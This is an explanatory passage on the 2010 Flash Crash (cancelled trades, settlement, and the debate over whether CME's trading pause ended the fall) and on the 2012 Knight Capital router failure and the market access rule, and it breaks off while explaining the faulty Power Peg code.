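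Some funds collapsed long after the futures had started to recover. Vanguard's Total Stock Market fund, which owns shares across the whole US market, fell with the market and followed the first part of its recovery, and the gap between the fund's buying and selling prices stayed small. By 2:53 the E-mini had risen to 1,118. Just before 2:55, the fund's buyers disappeared, and at 2:55:32 it traded at 15 cents, down from almost $57 at 2:00. An iShares fund of foreign growth companies traded below one cent at 2:58:14, nearly thirteen minutes after the E-mini's low.

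### How the falls ended

According to the September findings, prices recovered because firms that had finished checking their data and systems returned to trading. No exchange rule ended these falls. By 3:00, most securities were again trading close to their pre-crash prices.

Low prices gave these firms a strong reason to return. A trader who bought Accenture at $30 and sold it at $40 less than a minute later made a profit of a third. The E-mini's recovery made such purchases safer because it was a sign that the market as a whole had not collapsed, and because arbitrageurs could sell E-mini futures to hedge the cheap shares they bought. The rise in futures probably helped individual shares in this way, but too late to prevent the worst trades.

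Buyers returned to some securities sooner than others. Accenture's one-cent trades lasted seven seconds, and Procter & Gamble took about a minute to regain $60. But an iShares fund of large US growth companies, which had fallen below one cent at 2:47:28, had made up only about 90 percent of its loss by 2:56. The September findings suggest one reason is that some firms had gone back to trading by hand and could follow only some of the thousands of securities they normally quoted.

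A pause across all venues would probably have prevented Accenture's trades at one cent. Two weeks after the crash, SEC chairman Schapiro described to the Senate Banking Committee a rule that would stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Accenture had fallen about 7 percent by 2:46, and its best bid was down more than 25 percent by 2:47:47, so such a pause would very likely have begun before the first one-cent trade. But the first version of the rule covered only shares in the S&P 500, which did not then include Accenture, so it would not have helped Accenture or Vanguard's fund.

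## May 2010: cancelled trades, settlement and the distance from contagion

After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades, including the sales of Accenture at one cent, so the investors who had sold at that price got their shares back. Cancellation changed who lost money in the fall but, unlike a pause, did nothing to limit the fall itself.

### How the exchanges arrived at 60 percent

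The stock exchanges, not a government agency, decided which trades to cancel. As trading ended on 6 May, their officials agreed on a common standard, SEC chairman Schapiro told the Senate Banking Committee two weeks later. They would cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60 percent away from the security's last price at or before 2:40. This voided almost 21,000 trades in 326 securities, about 59 percent of them on Nasdaq. The standard also covered purchases at absurdly high prices, such as those at about $100,000 in five securities, including Apple's shares. Several options exchanges cancelled some of their own trades the next day.

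The exchanges acted under their rules on "clearly erroneous" trades. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) describes a similar rule at FINRA, the brokers' regulator. FINRA could cancel a trade only if its price was far enough from a reference price, usually the last sale on any venue. In regular hours the minimum distance was 10 percent for a share at $25 or less, 5 percent for one between $25 and $50, and 3 percent above that. For an event involving five or more securities, it was 10 percent for all of them. Officials could pick a higher figure on the day, and on 6 May they picked 60 percent without explaining why. Schapiro told the senators that the number felt arbitrary. The exchange BATS later told the SEC that the announcement came late because the markets had needed time to agree on the percentage.

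It did have one practical merit. By the CFTC and SEC staffs' count, only 7,164 trades were at prices 40 to 90 percent below the 2:40 price, so a cutoff anywhere in that range would have cancelled much the same trades. A cutoff at 10 percent would have cancelled more than 82,000 others, including many purchases by people who had intended to buy.

### Two sellers on either side of the line

Suppose two investors each owned 1,000 shares of a stock that traded at $50 at 2:40 and was back at $50 by the close. Both had stop-loss orders, which were filled at slightly different prices.

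| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $20.50 (59% below) | $19.50 (61% below) |
| Cash from the sale | $20,500 | $19,500 |
| Exchange's decision | trade stands | trade cancelled |
| Holding that evening | $20,500 in cash | 1,000 shares worth $50,000 |
| Loss | $29,500 | none |

A sold for $1,000 more than B and ended the day $29,500 worse off.

Anyone who sold Procter & Gamble at its low of $39.37, about 36 percent down, had to accept the loss. An Accenture holder who sold at about $30 at 2:47:47 lost more than a quarter of the shares' value, while one who sold at a cent seven seconds later lost nothing because that trade was cancelled. Schapiro said the SEC was examining whether brokers had properly served small investors who sold at 40 or 50 percent below the market, so some of those sellers may have had a claim against their brokers.

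The line also divided buyers. A's buyer kept a gain of $29,500, while B's buyer lost a gain of $30,500 and could have done worse. Suppose B's buyer had already resold the 1,000 shares at $40 as the price recovered. That sale was only 20 percent below the 2:40 price, so it would have stood, and the buyer would have owed 1,000 shares that the cancellation had taken away. Replacing them would have cost $50,000 against the $40,000 received, a loss of $10,000.

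Four firms, including Knight Capital, raised this danger with the SEC. They wanted exchanges to let such trades stand at a corrected price. At a corrected price of $45, B's buyer would still have lost $5,000, but it would have known throughout how many shares it held.

Senator Bunning, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, called the cancellations a bailout of sellers who had chosen to use market orders. That criticism is harsh on small investors who did not know what a stop-loss order could do. It applies better to the short sellers who made most of the sales at five cents or less, because without the cancellations they would have had to buy the shares back at normal prices.

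### Whether cancellations drive buyers away

Schapiro told the Senate Banking Committee that breaking trades discourages people from buying at very low prices, because they may lose what they bought. A trade looks like an error only if the price bounces back, so cancellation can take away a buyer's gain. If the price stays down, the trade is treated as fair and the buyer keeps the loss.

Suppose a buyer can pay $40 for a share that stood at $50 a few minutes earlier, and the share is equally likely to return to $50 or fall to $34. On average the purchase earns $2, half of the $10 gain minus half of the $6 loss. If the exchanges will cancel half of the profitable purchases, the average result becomes a loss of 50 cents, and a sensible buyer stays away. With these numbers, buying stops being worthwhile once the chance that a profitable purchase will be cancelled exceeds 40 percent.

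The SEC answered this when it approved new rules in September 2010, noting that exchanges had traditionally cancelled a trade only if its price was so far from the market that both sides should have suspected an error. That reasoning works well for a purchase at one cent, because the bids at that price were typically stub quotes and voiding the trades drove away no real buyers. But only about a third of the cancelled trades were at five cents or less. The SEC's answer offers little reassurance to someone considering paying $35 for a $50 share at 2:46, who could not know whether officials would later set the cancellation threshold at 10 percent or 60 percent.

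Traders in the E-mini did not have this worry because they knew from CME's published no-bust range which trades were safe from cancellation. CME Group cancelled none of its stock index trades that day. One broker, Newedge, asked the SEC for similar ranges for shares.

The new rules solved part of the problem. Exchanges would cancel trades at least 30 percent away from the reference price in an event involving 20 or more securities, and at least 10 percent away in one involving 5 to 19. Where the new single-stock pause applied, exchanges would measure the older thresholds of 10, 5 and 3 percent from the price that triggered the pause. If the 30 percent threshold had been in force on 6 May, A and B would both have got their shares back, and someone who bought at 20 percent below the reference price could have been fairly confident of keeping the purchase.

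A fixed threshold of 30 percent still means different outcomes for a seller at 29 percent and one at 31. The exchanges also kept some freedom to choose the reference price, and BATS admitted that the rules would not give complete certainty in every case. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, feared that a trader might deliberately cause an erroneous trade in one more security to move an event from the 10 percent threshold to the 30 percent one. The SEC replied that it would pursue any such manipulation.

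There is little sign that fear of cancellation prolonged the fall on 6 May, since buyers came back before anyone knew the cutoff for cancelling trades. The fear may still have kept some of them out during the worst minutes. Uncertainty about cancellations could make a thin market worse in two ways. The trading firm GETCO told the SEC that in turbulent markets some traders hold back until they know which of their trades will stand, and others trade more to protect positions they cannot be sure of.

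### What the cancellations were worth

The exchanges decided to cancel trades roughly an hour after most prices had recovered, so the decision cannot have helped stop the fall. It came after 4:00, too late to help an investor whose broker had demanded cash at 2:47. Cancellation undid the most extreme losses, at the expense of whoever had bought.

The sums involved were probably modest. In the trades more than 90 percent below the 2:40 price, sellers sold about 3.6 million shares for 16 cents each. If those shares were normally worth $40 each, which is a guess, cancellation returned roughly $140 million to the sellers. Assuming the same share value and average trade size, sellers lost about $190 million in the trades at 10 to 40 percent below, all of which stood. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, they suggest that cancellation reversed only part of the losses,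 and that the losses would have been too small and too widely spread to threaten the financial system even if every trade had stood.

### The payments due on 7 May

According to the CFTC and SEC staffs' May report, every clearing member paid the clearing houses in full and on time on the morning of Friday 7 May.

CME's clearing house moved $4.07 billion from losing positions to winning ones, about $2.9 billion of it for customers' positions and the rest for members' own. The clearing house of a smaller futures exchange, ICE Futures US, moved another $750 million. In shares and options, clearing houses demanded substantially larger deposits on Friday morning because of the price swings, and members also met those demands. The staffs gave no total for the extra deposits.

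The cancellations caused one practical problem, which was that the exchanges sent in their lists of trades late. The clearing house for shares had to delay its processing on Thursday night, while the one for options finished only slightly later than usual.

FINRA contacted more than 250 firms on 7 May. Ketchum, its head, told the senators that it had asked about funding, customers' debts, margin calls and the effect on firms' net capital. The answers revealed operational and other problems, none of which appeared to be systemic. Firms have a motive to play down their troubles, but a serious shortage of cash is hard to hide for long from a clearing house that collects from them every day.

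CME Group noted on 10 May that many share trades from the day of the crash remained unsettled, while all the futures trades had settled. This was to be expected, because share trades at that time normally settled three business days after the trade, so those made on Thursday 6 May were not due until Tuesday 11 May. The exchanges were also still working out which trades stood.

### Why the bill was so small

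The Dow stood at 10,445.84 at 2:42, lost another 573 points in five minutes, and then regained 543 in about a minute and a half. It closed at 10,520.32, which was 74 points above its level at 2:42 but 3.2 percent below the previous day's close. The clearing houses set their prices after the market had made up the sudden drop, so Friday's payments tested them against a fall of about 3 percent, although the Dow had at one point been down more than 9 percent.

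If the $152 billion of E-mini contracts outstanding the evening before moved by the same percentages as the Dow, those who had bet on a rise were down about $13.9 billion at the low and about $4.9 billion at the close. The clearing house collects less than these totals because it offsets gains against losses within each member's accounts. If the market had closed at its low, members' bills would have been almost three times as large. They might well have paid those too, but the events of 6 May don't show that they would have.

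Senator Warner, who opened the hearing, spoke of a loss of $1 trillion in about a quarter of an hour, a figure that people have often repeated since. It measures a change in market value, which is the latest price of each share multiplied by the number of shares in existence. The E-mini contracts came to about 1 percent of the value of US shares, which puts that value at around $15 trillion. The five-minute drop of 5.5 percent took off about $830 billion, and the whole fall from the previous day's close to the low took off about $1.4 trillion, so $1 trillion is a fair round number for the temporary fall. But it applies the price of the few shares traded at 2:47 to all the others, whose owners did nothing and soon saw the price return. Only people who sold during those minutes turned the drop into a loss, and their buyers made a matching gain.

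### How close it came to spreading

The Dow's low came within one percentage point of the market-wide circuit breaker's 10 percent threshold, but that gap is a poor measure of the remaining protection, because the threshold no longer halted trading so late in the day. The 73 minutes between the low and the close gave better protection, since the market needed fewer than 20 to make most of its recovery. A similar crash that began at 3:15 would also have been largely over by the close. One that began at 3:45 would have left many prices badly wrong at 4:00, when funds value their investors' holdings and clearing houses prepare their bills. Schapiro reported that exchange-traded funds had no trouble calculating their values on 6 May, because prices had steadied by then.

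The trading day lasts 390 minutes. If a crash were equally likely to begin at any moment, it would have about a 5 percent chance of beginning in the last 20 minutes. The true chance is probably higher, because many fast traders want to hold almost nothing overnight and so can absorb less of a large sale near the close.

A crash near the close could lead to further selling through margin loans, which investors take from brokers to buy shares. Suppose an investor owns $100,000 of shares, has borrowed $70,000 against them, and must keep a stake of at least 25 percent of their value. After the actual closing fall of 3.2 percent, the shares are worth $96,800 and the investor's stake is $26,800, or 27.7 percent, so the broker doesn't ask for more money. If the market closes at its low, down 9.16 percent, the shares are worth $90,840 and the stake is $20,840, or 22.9 percent. The investor must then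 add $1,870 in cash by the broker's deadline, or the broker sells about $7,480 of the shares. The sale is four times the missing amount because each dollar of sales raises the stake's percentage only a little. Many such sales the next morning would push prices down again and bring more investors below their minimum stakes.

A closing fall of that size would not by itself have made this spiral likely. The Dow lost more than twice as much on a single day in October 1987, and the financial system survived, though only barely. Cheap shares would also have attracted buyers overnight, once they had established that nothing had happened to the companies. At the hearing, Eric Noll of Nasdaq called the markets strong despite 17 bad minutes. For 6 May itself, the recovery and the on-time payments support his view.

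CME Group argued that if its futures market had been unavailable, the share markets might have been unable to absorb the extra selling, and the consequences could have been far worse. The argument is self-serving, and the fall had gathered speed in that same futures market. Still, it is plausible that investors who could not hedge with futures would have sold shares into order books that were already nearly empty.

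The more serious danger came from Europe. The Greek debt crisis had made investors nervous before the crash began. The euro had lost 7 percent in two weeks, by Noll's figures, and the price of insurance against a Greek default had risen. That afternoon a standard measure of expected swings in share prices reached its highest level in over a year. Senator Reed, who chaired the subcommittee, asked what would have happened if the Greek government had suddenly stopped its debt payments during the crash. He doubted that the pause in futures and the rebound would have been enough. Schapiro thought the speed of the rebound suggested that enough buyers had been willing all along, but sellers could not reach them. She accepted, though, that the fall might have gone much further, since nobody yet knew exactly what had caused it or ended it.

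In Reed's case, unlike a late crash, prices would have had a reason to stay down. Firms that had paused to check for a disaster would have found one, and fewer would have returned to buy. Clearing houses would have had to collect payments for a much larger fall from members who might have been owed money by Greece or European banks. A longer halt would have given members time to find cash but could not have restored the value of their assets. Schapiro told Reed that if the news were bad enough, the best anyone could hope for was an orderly decline.

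## 2010 to 2019: the dispute over whether the pause stopped the fall

CME Group gave the first explanation of how the fall ended. In its paper of 10 May 2010, it argued that its five-second pause had worked by "mustering liquidity", which led to the rebound. It also called futures a moderating factor in the crash. Both claims served CME Group's own interest, though it qualified the first claim with "arguably".

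Its evidence that futures had moderated the crash was a comparison with SPY, the fund that tracks the same index. At the height of the crash, trading in the E-mini was worth six to eight times as much as trading in SPY, yet the E-mini's price range within a minute shrank to as little as a fifth of the fund's. This suggests that the E-mini's order book was in better shape than the fund's. But futures led the fund down, and the E-mini had plunged in the half-second before the pause. The comparison also does not show what the E-mini would have done without a pause.

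The CFTC and SEC staffs were more careful in their September 2010 findings. They wrote that prices stabilized when trading resumed, and that the E-mini began to recover shortly afterwards, followed by SPY. This account gives the order of events without claiming that the pause caused the recovery. By 2016, however, Aldrich and colleagues described the pause as commonly credited with the recovery.

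Kirilenko and colleagues changed their emphasis between versions of their paper. In December 2010, they mainly asked whether high-frequency traders had caused the crash, and concluded that these traders had worsened it but not triggered it. By May 2014, they were writing that the pause had interrupted a downward spiral. They recommended more short pauses followed by auctions, because slower traders need a few seconds to decide on what terms they will buy. The final article describes the pause but does not recommend such pauses or credit this one with the recovery.

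### Who could have absorbed the sale

The final article's main evidence is that high-frequency traders and market makers had limited capacity to buy. Their combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts from 3 to 6 May, which is 8 percent of the 75,000 contracts that the large seller's program had to sell. If they had started with no position and bought everything at the rate the program sold before the pause, they could have continued for little more than two minutes.

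The fastest of these firms seem to have traded much as usual during the fall, though the estimates by Kirilenko and colleagues are imprecise. Outside the crash, high-frequency traders sold about 31 contracts in a second when the price fell by one step of a quarter point. During the crash, that estimate changed by only about one contract, with a margin of error of roughly 14 either way, which rules out a wholesale change in behavior but not a moderate one. Market makers normally cushioned a fall by buying about 15 contracts for each step down, but during the crash they bought only about one.

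These regressions explain less than 4 percent of the second-to-second changes in holdings, so "unchanged" describes an average tendency. The high-frequency traders did change in their share of the aggressive sales made just before the price dropped a step, which fell from 55 percent on the three earlier days to 39 percent on 6 May. Most of the lost share went to a mixed group that included arbitrageurs.

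In the last seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders were mostly trading with one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, while their combined position changed by only about 200 contracts. The 2014 version calls this a "hot potato" effect, because the contracts kept changing hands but almost none went to anyone who would keep them.

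Nothing traded during the pause, so the intermediaries' holdings did not change and they gained no spare capacity. If the pause worked, it did so by breaking the chain of rapid resales or by giving other buyers time to send orders.

The 2014 version identifies those other buyers. In the table, a plus sign means a group bought more contracts than it sold.

| Group | Fall (2:32:00 to 2:45:28) | Recovery (2:45:33 to 3:08:00) |
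|---|---|---|
| Fundamental sellers | −83,599 | −110,177 |
| Fundamental buyers | +49,665 | +110,369 |
| Mixed group, including arbitrageurs | +31,446 | +3,909 |
| High-frequency traders | +1,368 | −2,477 |
| Market makers | +1,205 | −1,566 |
| Small traders | −85 | −58 |

The recovery lasted longer than the fall, so per-minute rates are easier to compare than totals. Net selling by fundamental sellers dropped from about 6,200 contracts a minute during the fall to 4,900 during the recovery, while net buying by fundamental buyers rose from about 3,700 to 4,900. High-frequency traders and market makers sold slightly more than they bought as the price rose, so they did not supply the buying that lifted it.

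The table has two weaknesses as evidence about the pause. An account counts as a fundamental buyer only if its net purchases at the end of the day equal at least 15 percent of its volume, so someone who bought near the low and sold an hour later may fall into the mixed group. The recovery column also covers more than 22 minutes, but the dispute is about the first few seconds. The 2014 version does add that fundamental sellers kept selling heavily at the start of the recovery, and that the mixed group again bought what the fundamental buyers did not. The mixed group's total for the whole period is small because its later sales offset its early purchases.

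*High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) also found that slow traders did the buying in other crashes, attracted by the low price, while high-frequency traders added to the selling pressure even when the exchange paid them to provide immediate trading. This is consistent with the argument for a pause, since slow traders benefit most from extra seconds, but also with the view that a low enough price attracts buyers without one. In a model by Huang and Wang, which Kirilenko and colleagues use to interpret their results, buyers absorb a sudden excess of selling only once the price has dropped far enough to reward them for the risk.

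### The broken link between futures and the fund

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, offered a different explanation based on arbitrage. They argued that markets become fragile when traders stop closing price gaps between markets, because a large seller in one market then depends only on the buyers there. Menkveld and Yueshen had detailed records of the sale from Waddell & Reed and sampled the order book every 25 milliseconds. According to Aldrich and colleagues, the paper dated the breakdown of arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY to about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, and its end to about 2:53:33.

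In INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's online magazine, the two economists added that the shares whose prices first diverged across venues were also the first to crash. They describe their evidence as suggestive, which is fair because falling liquidity could cause both the price gaps and the crash.

To measure the link, Aldrich and colleagues tracked how orders for SPY on Nasdaq, in New Jersey, changed in the milliseconds after each change in the E-mini's price in Chicago. On 6 May the response normally began after seven or eight milliseconds, about twice the time light takes to travel that distance. The response continued until the pause, then disappeared until about 2:55.

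In the last minute of the fall, traders on Nasdaq were still reacting to futures prices within milliseconds, but nobody was closing the gap between the futures and the fund. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the arbitrageurs, who had been buying futures and selling the fund throughout the fall, had reached the limits that their clearing firms, which guaranteed their trades, set on how much they could hold. New firms needed several minutes to take their place.

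The pause did not repair this link, which was worse afterwards. But the link's later repair cannot have ended the fall, because by 2:53 the E-mini was already above its 2:40 level and the price gap had not closed.

The direction of the price gap also makes it harder to credit the pause with stopping the fall. For about three minutes from shortly after 2:46:30, buyers of SPY paid up to five index points more than the matching futures price, and sometimes more than that, even though SPY had no five-second pause of its own. This suggests that buyers were returning to both products, not only to the one that CME had paused. The comparison is not clean, however, because SPY traders could see that futures had stopped falling.

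### A late price feed

Aldrich and colleagues also proposed a rival cause for the recovery. Nearly a fifth of the trading in SPY that day took place off the exchanges, and firms had 90 seconds to report those trades to FINRA. From 2:42:45, some of the reports on the public price feed arrived late, and the delay grew to 90 seconds at 2:46:18. The rules required a label marking reports as out of sequence only once the delay reached 90 seconds, so for three and a half minutes old prices appeared unlabeled among current ones.

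The researchers divided 34 sample days into quarter-seconds and looked for any in which reported SPY prices differed by more than 50 cents. They found 878 on 6 May, all after 2:42:45. Six of the other days had one each, and the rest had none. On 6 May, about half of the quarter-seconds between 2:42:45 and 2:46:18 had such a gap. A trading program receiving prices that jumped back and forth like this might reasonably have stopped buying until the correct price was clear.

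According to Aldrich and colleagues, the market kept falling for about 15 seconds after CME's pause ended and the E-mini reopened, and turned only when the late reports stopped for about five seconds. On this view, the pause mattered at most indirectly, by giving the reporting firms a chance to catch up.

The timing does not fit futures well. In the December 2010 version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper, the E-mini moves up and down for a few seconds after the pause and begins a rapid rise at 2:45:38. The late reports stopped about ten seconds later, at 2:45:48, and the labels appeared 40 seconds after the rise began, so neither change can have started it. CME's records also put the E-mini's low at the moment of the pause. The fund may well have turned later than futures, as the staffs' findings imply, and the cleaner price feed may have helped it.

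The start of the fall presents a similar problem, because Aldrich and colleagues date the steep decline to 2:41 or 2:42, before the first late reports. They called their interpretation preliminary and accepted that frantic trading might have caused the delays.

The case against Navinder Sarao, the London trader accused of spoofing, suggested another possible explanation for a rebound. The CFTC alleged that his program pushed the E-mini's price down while it ran, and that the price typically bounced back when he switched it off. Aldrich and colleagues' estimates make this explanation unlikely. On their sample days, adding 2,400 sell orders where his program usually placed them lowered the price by about 0.0015 index points over the next five seconds, and the same estimate implies that removing them would raise it by the same small amount. An average over 34 days is a weak guide to an almost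 empty order book, but the effect would have to be thousands of times larger to explain the 40-point rise after the pause.

### A simulated crash

The same researchers built a model to see whether ordinary trading habits could produce a crash without any bad news. It has two high-frequency traders and a third participant, representing everybody else, who buys, sells or adds orders to the book at random. The high-frequency traders watch the last two price changes. If the price has dropped two steps, they sell to every buyer at the best price and then post new orders at lower prices. They do the reverse after a rise.

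Each run lasted the equivalent of about 17 minutes. Aldrich and colleagues counted a crash if the price moved more than 5 percent within a minute, in either direction. They ran the model 100 times for each level of participation by the ordinary traders, then repeated the exercise with selling tilted upwards by 9 percent to represent Waddell & Reed's program. These are some of the results:

| Chance that ordinary traders act at any moment | Crashes in 100 runs | Crashes with the extra selling |
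|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 11 | 22 |
| 60% | 45 | 54 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 30% | 70 | 81 |
| 10% | 80 | 92 |

The extra selling makes crashes more frequent at every level shown, but the presence of ordinary traders has a much larger effect. Their orders break up runs of price changes in one direction. When few of them are trading, two downward price changes are enough to start the fast traders selling to each other at ever lower prices.

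The model supports the idea that a crash ends when other buyers return, but it contains no pause, so it cannot show what brings them back. Adding a pause would not settle much, because the result would depend on an assumption about whether buyers return, which is the point in dispute. The five-second pause equals 500 of the model's periods. If ordinary traders acted half the time, they would add about 150 orders during the pause, and the market would reopen with plenty of buyers. At 0.1 percent, the lowest participation rate the researchers tried, they would add fewer than one order.

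### Testing the claim for the pause

Stop logic pauses trading when the market is under the most strain, and prices may be about to turn by then anyway. The more often such falls would reverse without a pause, the less the timing of the turn shows that the pause helped. As an invented example, suppose that 80 out of 100 such falls turn within ten seconds when the pause is useful, and that only 20 would turn that quickly on their own. An observer who started with even odds and then saw one quick turn should put the chance that the pause was useful at 80 percent. If 60 of the 100 would have turned anyway, that chance is only 57 percent. The real rates cannot be estimated from a single crash.

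The best evidence that the pause helped stop the fall covers only the next trade, not the whole recovery. The December 2010 version reports that the next trade would have taken the E-mini down another 6.5 points, to 1,049.50. The pause prevented that drop and may have kept it from triggering more stop-loss orders. The large seller was still active and the order book was almost empty, and nothing suggested that prices were about to turn.

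The reopening auction is further evidence. It matched 1,753 contracts, more than all the buy orders in the book had totaled just before the pause. Aldrich and colleagues found that the book's excess of sell orders then shrank to its pre-crash level and later became an excess of buy orders.

In the 14 seconds to 2:45:27, the E-mini traded at least 1,900 contracts a second, so the auction matched less than one second's worth of that trading. There were buyers before the pause, but most were fast firms that sold again at once. Without knowing who bought in the auction, one cannot use it to show that the pause brought in a different kind of buyer.

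Longer-term buyers also appear to have been arriving already. Fundamental buyers had bought a net 49,665 contracts while the price was still dropping, and a 5 percent fall in a few minutes, with no news to explain it, was likely to attract more. The chain of stop-loss selling might have ended by itself once the orders ran out. The pause very probably cut short the last plunge. It may also have caused the recovery, but the evidence is mostly that the two coincided once, and there is no similar fall without a pause for comparison.

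CME could help to distinguish between the explanations by establishing how many stop-loss orders were waiting below 1,056. If they covered only a few hundred contracts, the plunge was nearly over, but if they covered many thousands, the pause prevented a much worse fall.

A record of every order sent during the five seconds, including which account sent it, would also help. Buy orders from accounts that had been inactive until the pause would support CME's explanation, while a steady flow from accounts already buying would suggest that prices would have recovered without the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues could identify the accounts but saw only completed trades, and Aldrich and colleagues had the orders without the account names.

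The most convincing test would compare many falls that just triggered stop logic with many that just missed its six-point limit. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so any consistent difference in what followed would be due to the pause. The 29 activations up to May 2010 are too few for this test.

Outside researchers are unlikely to run the tests that need account records. The CFTC closed academic access to the data after Kirilenko and colleagues released their first results, and they wrote in 2014 that probably nobody else would ever be able to check their findings.

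## 1 August 2012: Knight's 45 minutes and the safeguards that did not stop them

By the summer of 2012, US markets had two safeguards that did not exist during the Flash Crash. Exchanges had to pause trading in a single stock, on every venue at once, if its price moved too far too fast. Brokers had to block their own orders once they exceeded preset limits. Neither safeguard stopped the faulty orders from Knight Capital's router. The exchanges paused only five or six of the 154 stocks the router was trading, and Knight had not built the automatic block that the rule for brokers required.

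### Single-stock pauses

The SEC (2010) approved the single-stock pause on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash. If a stock moved 10 percent within five minutes, its listing exchange had to pause trading in it for five minutes, and all other venues had to follow. The listing exchange then reopened the stock. It could wait longer if buy and sell orders were badly out of balance, but other exchanges could resume without it ten minutes after the pause began. The rule dealt with the main weakness of the New York Stock Exchange's slowdowns in 2010, which sellers could avoid by trading elsewhere.

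The exchanges extended the pauses to more stocks in stages. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Expanding the Pilot Rule* (2011) added the last group of stocks, with wider triggers because the exchanges expected them to be more volatile and trade less.

| Stocks | Covered from | Move within five minutes that triggers a pause |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 companies | June 2010 | 10% |
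| Russell 1000 companies and selected exchange-traded products | September 2010 | 10% |
| All others at $1 or more | August 2011 | 30% |
| All others below $1 | August 2011 | 50% |

The pauses applied only from 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. so that they would not interfere with exchanges' existing procedures for the open and the close, according to the SEC's approval order in the Federal Register (2010). Some firms objected to these hours. Credit Suisse told the SEC that 6 percent of a day's trading in S&P 500 stocks typically took place before 9:45 and 18 percent after 3:35, and that prices tended to swing most in those periods. The broker TD Ameritrade argued that the many small investors whose orders trade at the open should have the same protection as everyone else. Knight wanted fewer pauses, so it asked for a trigger of at least 15 percent and said it preferred "unencumbered market forces"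 wherever possible.

Knight's router began sending faulty orders when the market opened at 9:30. No price move, however large, could trigger a trading pause until 9:45, a third of the way through the 45 minutes.

After 9:45, exchanges paused a few stocks. Arab News' *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* (2012) named five: CoreLogic, China Cord Blood, Kronos Worldwide, Trinity Industries and Molycorp. A Bloomberg report in Financial Advisor counted at least six. China Cord Blood rose more than 150 percent. The other four moved 11 to 19 percent, too little for the 30 percent trigger, so they were presumably among the larger companies subject to the 10 percent trigger.

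Many more stocks moved sharply, including 37 whose price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Some of those moves probably came before 9:45, and others may have been too gradual to trigger a pause. A small company's stock could rise 5 percent a minute without triggering one, because the gain over five minutes would be only 28 percent, but after half an hour the price would have more than quadrupled. Shares in Wizzard Software, which was not one of the five companies that Arab News named, rose from $3.50 at the previous evening's close to $14.76 that morning.

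A pause also did not stop the router, which could keep trading the other 153 stocks while one was paused for five minutes. Across 154 stocks, 45 minutes of trading adds up to 6,930 stock-minutes. Six pauses of ten minutes each would have removed 60 of those, or less than 1 percent. The pauses may have prevented a somewhat larger share of Knight's trades if the router was especially active in the stocks that moved most.

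Two days later, SEC chairman Schapiro said in a statement in an SEC (2012) news digest that the new pauses had helped to limit the impact. That is fair for the few stocks they stopped, whose other buyers and sellers got five minutes to find a sensible price, but the claim is hard to extend to Knight's own position, which still reached billions of dollars. City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported the NYSE's statement that its circuit breakers had operated normally. That was probably true as well, since the rule as written did not cover most of the morning's price moves.

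The exchange's floor staff also tried to steady individual stocks by hand. Jason Weisberg, a trader on the floor, told Bloomberg that officials caught most of the unusual moves very quickly but that too many happened at once to catch them all. The limit up-limit down price bands would not take effect for months. The market-wide circuit breaker was never close to triggering because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in nearly equal amounts, which put little pressure on the market as a whole. The S&P 500 ended the day down 0.3 percent.

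### What the market access rule required of Knight

The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010. It applied to brokers with a direct connection to an exchange, who had to comply from 14 July 2011, although the SEC deferred some requirements until the end of that November. A broker had to:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a total credit or capital limit set in advance;
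- block erroneous orders, including those with an unreasonable price or size and those that looked like duplicates;
- keep a written description of these controls;
- review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify that they complied with the rule.

As written, the rule closely matched Knight's failure, in which the router sent millions of duplicate orders that took the firm past any sensible capital limit. The rule also required the controls to work before an order reached the market, so a report to managers after the trades, even an accurate one, did not satisfy it.

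Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's systems before the July 2011 deadline and concluded that they met the rule. According to the SEC, the assessment mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. Nobody asked what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The written description of the controls was incomplete for about a year, and staff who were supposed to evaluate them first had to find out what they were. In March 2012, the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a weaker statement than the rule required. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, and the chief executive believed he was certifying compliance.

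Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. It ran a weekend disaster-recovery exercise with test data, and one of its trading desks was still using that data to produce automatic price quotes when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible and added a line to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could send bad orders for other reasons.

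How much of this broke the rule's plain terms is open to some argument. The rule explicitly required preset capital limits, but the SEC also faulted Knight for how it installed software and for leaving old code on its servers. The law firm WilmerHale observed in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that these subjects were closer to a separate regulation on trading systems, which the SEC had proposed in 2013. WilmerHale added that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the market access rule, so the Knight case was itself a guide to the rule's meaning. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first under the rule when it announced a $12 million penalty. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

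### How 212 orders became four million trades

Knight handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares, and its router, SMARS, handled about 1 percent or more of the total. Other parts of Knight's system passed the router a customer's whole order, known as a parent order. The router split it into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges and other venues. SMARS ran on eight servers.

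The faulty code was a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Originally, a counter added up the shares bought or sold for each parent order, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, and Power Peg could no longer detect when a parent order was complete. Nobody noticed because the function was not in use and Knight did not test it after the change.

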